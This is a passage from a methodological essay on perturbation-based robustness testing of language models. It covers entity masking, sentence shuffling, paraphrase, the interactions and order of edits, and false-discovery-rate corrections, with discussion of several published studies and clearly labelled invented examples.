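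The 7 points lost with pseudonyms could still be due to the model no longer recalling facts about the company, or to the loss of evidence in the name itself. To test for memory, the tester can ask the question without the text, once with the real name and once with a pseudonym. If the model does better with the real name, it is drawing on what it knows about the company. To test for lost evidence, the tester can ask people who don't know the companies to answer from the original and pseudonymised texts. If they are also less accurate with pseudonyms, the names contained information that the rest of the text did not, such as the word "Foods", which indicates what Halvor makes.

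If masking hardly lowers accuracy, the tester can ask the model in a separate conversation to name the masked companies, then score the recognised and unrecognised texts as two groups. Suppose the model recognises nine companies in ten, and its accuracy stays at 84% on those texts but falls from 84% to 72% on the rest. Overall accuracy then drops by only about one point, and recognition probably explains the stable score in the first group. Recognised companies tend to be larger and better known, so the tester should compare each group's masked score with its own unmasked score, not with the other group's score.

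## Whether different perturbations measure different things

Suppose that shuffling the sentences of a set of texts, paraphrasing them, shifting their genre and masking their entities each lower a model's accuracy by about five points. The model may rely separately on order, wording, genre and names, or it may lose a few points after any disturbance, in which case all four tests measure the same general sensitivity.

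The average drops can't settle this, but the individual texts can. Take 160 base texts that a model answers correctly, and suppose that one shuffle makes it fail on 20 of them and masking makes it fail on another set of 20. If the failures were unrelated, about 20 × 20/160 = 2.5 texts would be in both sets. Some overlap beyond that is likely in any case, because texts on which the model was nearly undecided are vulnerable to everything. The tester therefore needs a comparison, such as a second shuffle in a different random order:

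| Edits compared (invented results) | Texts that fail under both |
|---|---|
| Two different shuffles | 13 of 20 |
| A shuffle and masking, if the edits are interchangeable | about 13 of 20 |
| A shuffle and masking, if they remove different evidence | perhaps 4 of 20 |

Few published studies report overlaps of this kind, so the debate rests mostly on averages.

### The case that edits are interchangeable

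Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that different perturbations are largely equivalent ways of adding noise, and that once a model has mastered a task, it becomes robust on that task without further effort.

Nine open-weight models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions, combining two wordings of the prompt template, two or four worked examples, two temperatures (settings for how random the answers are) and three noise conditions. The noise conditions were no noise, a tab or similar character in place of every space, and a random string at each end of the prompt. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

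A model that is usually right will often give the same answer to different versions of a text, so the researchers compared the results with a random baseline. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each of 24 versions, independently of the others, it gets all 24 right 0.97²⁴ = 48% of the time. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews, compared with a baseline of 33% to 54%. Across all pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

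The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that every question is equally hard, while most models' errors fall on a few hard ones. For example, a model that is always right on 94 of 100 reviews and has a 50% chance of being right on each version of the other six has an accuracy of 97% and a consistency of 94%.

The 92.4% also depends heavily on the choice of datasets, whose average accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Within one dataset, accuracy can be a poor guide to consistency. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had accuracies within a point of each other on a set of yes/no reading questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. The paper also draws on a separate benchmark of questions about tables, where a model that is wrong every time counts as stable. On the benchmark's financial questions, the most robust of the 14 models listed is Llama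 3.1 8B, which scored 4%.

The evidence that edits are interchangeable is an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in right and wrong answers each factor explains. No factor explained more than about 0.5%. A factor with such a small share can still change accuracy by an amount that matters, because most of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others. If half of the answers come from a condition with 80% accuracy and half from one with 75%, the condition explains only 0.36% of the variance, but a five-point drop would matter to most testers. The largest share in the study was for noise on a set of questions about which of two responses is better. It implies that accuracy in each condition typically differed from the mean across conditions by about three points.

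The choice of edits also limits the conclusion. None of them shuffled sentences, changed the genre or masked names. The paraphrases reworded the template shared by all the questions in a dataset but left the questions alone, and changing the temperature doesn't edit the text at all. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend beyond light edits that keep the meaning. Their view is plausible for those edits, because an extra tab and a reworded instruction leave all the evidence in place, so neither is likely to change an answer unless the decision was close.

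### When the damage depends on the task

If edits were interchangeable in general, an edit that does a lot of damage on one task should do a lot on others. FLUKE, the test suite by Otmakhova and colleagues, applies 17 kinds of edit to four classification tasks and a selection of them to two more tasks. Its score is the share of items that are losses or gains. The table gives averages over eight models for the first two tasks and five for the others:

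| Edit | Finding names | Resolving pronouns | School arithmetic | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and items from underrepresented regions | 25.8% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| Capitalization | 11.5% | 7.6% | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| Active to passive | 7.7% | 26.2% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Negation | 7.4% | 24.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| Casual style | 8.8% | 15.8% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Spelling | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

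The differences make sense because capital letters help a model find names, and the grammar of a sentence helps it work out who "she" is. A large score can also reflect an improvement. With unfamiliar names, the entities more often became easier for the models to find than harder.

Across all 17 edits, the average effects on finding names and resolving pronouns have a rank correlation of about 0.4. With so few edits, that is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the effects are unrelated, so Otmakhova and colleagues' description of the two patterns as "almost orthogonal" is a little strong. Changing a text's length or style disturbed both tasks, and small changes to spelling or word endings disturbed neither. The damage therefore seems to depend partly on the size of the edit and partly on what the task requires.

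The results also show general instability. When DeepSeek R1 looked for names, its score was between 8% and 15% for every edit except the one with unfamiliar names. A model that reacts about equally to a misspelling, a synonym and a change to the passive voice probably changes many of its answers even when the text isn't edited.

FLUKE also partly supports the sceptics. GPT-5 had mastered the arithmetic problems, and no edit except negation changed its result on more than 4% of them. But greater competence did not reduce sensitivity to every edit equally. Between the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the score for misspelled arithmetic problems fell from 10% to 2%, while the score for negation fell only from 22% to 18%. However, many of the negations change the correct answer, and the sceptics' argument covers only edits that should preserve it.

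### A gap of 19.7 points

*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (May 2026) claims most directly that different kinds of edit have different effects. It compares edits to the wording, such as paraphrases and synonyms, with edits to the presentation, such as new formatting and reordering. Ten models answered mathematics problems and questions that require facts from several documents, either reasoning step by step or alternating between reasoning and actions. After the researchers matched the edits for severity, rewording changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes in presentation did. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning method.

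The abstract reports the checks that failed. The 68 combinations come from only ten models, and the gap was no longer significant under stricter assumptions about how results from related combinations depend on each other. Using another rewriter changed which combinations had the largest gaps. A second judge model agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.50), and its verdicts gave a positive gap in just 20 of the 36 combinations it checked. Without models from the Qwen family, the average gap was 11.1 points.

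Other figures from the study are hard to reconcile with the headline result. In a breakdown of 28 combinations, the gap is positive in only 14 and averages about five points, although the headline result allows just four exceptions in 68. The two calculations presumably differ, perhaps in how they match for severity, and if so, the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. The direction of the gap may well be right, but 19.7 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

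Altered meaning is another possible cause. A bad synonym can change the meaning of a question, which new formatting can hardly do, and the study leaves human checks of equivalence to later work. The same weakness is more obvious in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025). Random changes to 10% of a security log reduced models' performance by less than 5%, and paraphrasing reduced it much more, but the paraphraser also "subtly introduces misleading or shifted context". Point-of-view edits affected moral judgments much more than surface edits did, but the cause is equally uncertain because the prompt changed as well.

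Rewording also does not always do more harm than meaningless noise. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random edits to the wording lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic wording did in six of seven models. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered four kinds of input to AI agents in three ways each, and found that where an edit was made mattered more than how it corrupted the information. Comparing a paraphrased question with a reformatted document changes both the location and the type of edit.

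Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different edits. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues varied the prompt around a question, while FLUKE and the study of agents changed the question itself. The two sides do disagree about whether paraphrase is just another kind of noise, but one paraphrased a shared instruction and the other paraphrased the problem to be solved. Deciding between them would require applying template edits, paraphrases, shuffles and masks of matched size to the same questions, then counting how often the different edits make a model fail on the same items.

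### Several edits to the same literary passages

Hicke and Mimno came closer to this design in *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025). They trained models to identify which of 27 authors or five genres a single sentence of 20 to 50 words came from. They then altered the test sentences by removing capital letters or punctuation, masking proper nouns or very common words such as "the" and "she", shuffling the words, or doing all of these together.

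Removing capitals and punctuation slightly lowered accuracy at identifying authors but barely affected accuracy at identifying genre, or even improved it, which fits the idea that punctuation is a personal habit. Masking proper nouns had a fairly small effect on both tasks. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy so much that Flan-T5 XL, a three-billion-parameter model, did worse than a simple classifier that ignores word order.

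Masking common words also lowered accuracy, but when Hicke and Mimno masked the same number of random words, accuracy fell further, by about another 8% for Llama 3 8B and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL. Without that comparison, the first result would have seemed to confirm an old finding that common words help identify authors. When the task was identifying authors, the number of masked words explained most of the difference between masking pronouns, prepositions and other groups. This part of the experiment largely supports the sceptics, since several apparently different edits mostly measured how much text was missing.

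A model may also name the author because it memorized the novel during pretraining. Hicke and Mimno kept one novel per author out of the training set and drew their conclusions about the edits from those novels. This prevents a model from learning the test novel's names and subjects during training on the task, but the novel may still have been in its pretraining data. So they also asked the models who had written each sentence before training them on the task. Llama 3 8B named the right author for 33% of the sentences in the authorship set, and Flan-T5 XL for 0.01%, a single sentence. After training, Llama correctly attributed 134 sentences by Charles Dickens, 133 of which it had also attributed correctly before training.

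The same edit can measure different things in two models. When masking lowers Flan-T5's accuracy, the model has probably lost evidence of style, whereas a drop in Llama's accuracy may mean that the altered sentence no longer matches one the model memorized. Hicke and Mimno suggest that this difference explains why masking pronouns was unusually harmful to Flan-T5 but not to Llama. Averaging results across the two models would hide both effects.

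### Masking and paraphrase on authorship representations

An earlier study, *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), compared masking with paraphrase to test whether a model called UAR recognises people by style or by subject. UAR turns a set of texts into a list of numbers so that texts by the same person get similar lists. The researchers expected masking to remove mostly subject matter and paraphrase to remove mostly style.

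For the masking test, they trained versions of the model on text without nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of all tokens, and then tested them on normal text. Performance changed little, and with some collections it improved. For the paraphrase test, they trained on normal text and reworded the texts whose author the model had to find. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always by the right author and 0.5 if the second always is. SBERT, a general model of meaning, served as a comparison:

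| Texts | UAR, original → paraphrased | SBERT, original → paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 → 0.139 | 0.203 → 0.167 |
| Reddit comments | 0.263 → 0.026 | 0.043 → 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 → 0.025 | 0.165 → 0.069 |

UAR's score fell far more than SBERT's. On the Reddit comments this is weak evidence, because SBERT started at 0.043 and could barely fall further. The other two rows are more convincing because UAR started ahead of SBERT and ended behind it. Different starting scores could explain why one drop was larger, but not why the two models changed order.

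Together, the two results suggest that UAR is not merely fragile, since losing half its training words would then probably have reduced its performance too. The comparison is not quite even, because the masking was done in training, where a model can adapt, and the paraphrasing only in the test. Masking the test texts too would have shown whether UAR can work without content words that it has learned to use.

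### Two edits at once

Applying two edits to the same text is another way to find out whether they remove the same evidence. Suppose a model's accuracy on a set of texts is:

| Version | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | – |
| Shuffled | 74% | 6 points |
| Masked | 70% | 10 points |
| Shuffled and masked | 69% | 11 points |

If the two effects simply added up, the last version would score 80 − 6 − 10 = 64%. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), which combined typing errors with English in the style of second-language writers, uses the formula

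interaction = (drop from A + drop from B) − drop from both.

Here the difference is (6 + 10) − 11 = +5 points. A positive result is called *subadditive*, meaning that the edits together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative result is called *superadditive*.

The +5 is probably due to masking and shuffling removing overlapping evidence. In the Keller text, names and sentence order both help a reader work out who refused to sign. Once masking has made that unclear, shuffling removes less additional information.

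The same numbers can also appear when the evidence doesn't overlap at all, because accuracy has a floor. Suppose the model can answer 68% of the questions correctly without reading the text. Only 12 of its 80 points then depend on the text. Shuffling leaves 6 of those 12, or a half, and masking leaves 2, or a sixth. If the two edits act independently, a twelfth of the 12 points should survive both, which is one point, and the predicted accuracy is exactly 69%. Other floors give other predictions:

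| Accuracy without the text | Predicted with both edits | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 3 points |
| 60% | 67% | 2 points |
| 68% | 69% | None |

The tester should therefore ask the questions once without the text before interpreting an interaction. The 2026 study of typing errors treats its interaction scores as purely descriptive for a similar reason, since benchmark scores can't go below zero or above 100%.

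The choice of scale matters even without a floor. If the effects add up in log-odds instead of percentage points, the prediction for both edits together is 62%, and the excess grows from five points to seven. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results with the same problem for hints about a user, such as race and gender. By one measure, two hints together had clearly less effect than the sum of their separate effects, but another test of additivity showed almost no interaction. A tester should choose the formula before seeing the results.

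An interaction is also harder to estimate than a single drop, because it combines four scores. For each text, the tester adds the scores on the original and the doubly edited version, then subtracts the scores on the two singly edited versions. The interaction is the average of these values, here 0.05, or 5 points. If the average of their squares is 0.3, the paired standard error with 200 texts is 3.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +13 points. With about 460 texts, the same average would be just significant.

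*Brittlebench* found that pairs of edits usually did more damage than single edits, with drops of up to about 45% for Qwen3 8B on MMLU. This does not show that the effects are superadditive, because two edits together can do more damage than either alone but less than the sum of their separate effects. That is the case in the invented example, where the interaction is positive.

### The order in which edits are applied

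*Brittlebench* also found that applying the same two edits in the opposite order could give substantially different results. When a language model does the paraphrasing, it may undo some effects of an earlier shuffle. Given the shuffled Keller text, for example, it may put the events back in sequence or replace an unclear "she" with a name. If the tester paraphrases first and shuffles afterward, the disordered events and unclear pronouns remain in the text.

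The order of masking and paraphrase also matters. If masking comes first, the rewriter may turn "[COMPANY-1]" into "the company", which removes a tag that the test relies on. If paraphrase comes first, it may introduce a new form of a name, such as "Halvor", that the masking program misses. Order can matter even for masking and shuffling when a text has several people and the program numbers the placeholders as they appear.

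A sensible default is to change the genre or wording first, check the result, mask the names, and then shuffle the sentences. This puts the edits that need a rewriter before the mechanical ones. The masking program should receive the sentences in a readable order because it has to link "Ms Keller" to "Maria Keller". If the order of the edits is itself of interest, different orders count as different perturbations and need separate scores.

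### Predicting the pattern first

Four edits can produce 15 altered versions of each text: four with one edit, six with two, four with three and one with all of them. With that many results, some pattern will nearly always suggest an explanation. A prediction written down beforehand is much better evidence, especially if it says where there should be *no* drop. For a set of stories like Keller's, it might be:

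| Question | Shuffled | Paraphrased | Names masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she lose her job over the figures? | Some drop | No drop | Little or no drop |
| What does the company probably sell? | No drop | No drop | Drop |
| Did the same person write this other text? | Little or no drop | Drop | Little or no drop |

A model that is generally fragile would lose accuracy in every cell, so this pattern would be hard to explain as noise.

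In the study of agents, the researchers predicted which combinations of model and task should show a gap, then tested a model they had not used before. They retracted two earlier claims about how the edits affected the agents' reasoning because those claims failed on the new data. The predicted gap appeared in three of four combinations but averaged only about one point. The significant result they report (*p* ≈ 0.001) comes from pooling the new combinations with the old ones, where the gap was 13 points. Pooling weakens the test because the old results helped shape the prediction and so can't also confirm it.

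### Many tests, some of them lucky

If no edit has any effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 19% with four independent tests, and would be 58% with FLUKE's 17 kinds of edit. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

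The usual alternative controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. The largest *p*-value that meets its limit is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. With eight invented results:

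| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.013 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.019 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.031 | No |
| 6–8 | 0.12, 0.30, 0.62 | 0.038–0.050 | No |

Without a correction, five results would count as significant. Bonferroni would keep only the first.

*DISTRACT* (2026) controls the false discovery rate across four ways of degrading the input to vision-language systems. Even with such a correction, testers still need to be careful with null results, especially when they claim that two edits measure different things. Suppose shuffling lowers accuracy by 6 points (*p* = 0.04) and masking lowers it by 5 points (*p* = 0.08). The drops differ by only one point, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model relies on order but not on names. To support that claim, the tester has to test the difference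 between the two drops, text by text.
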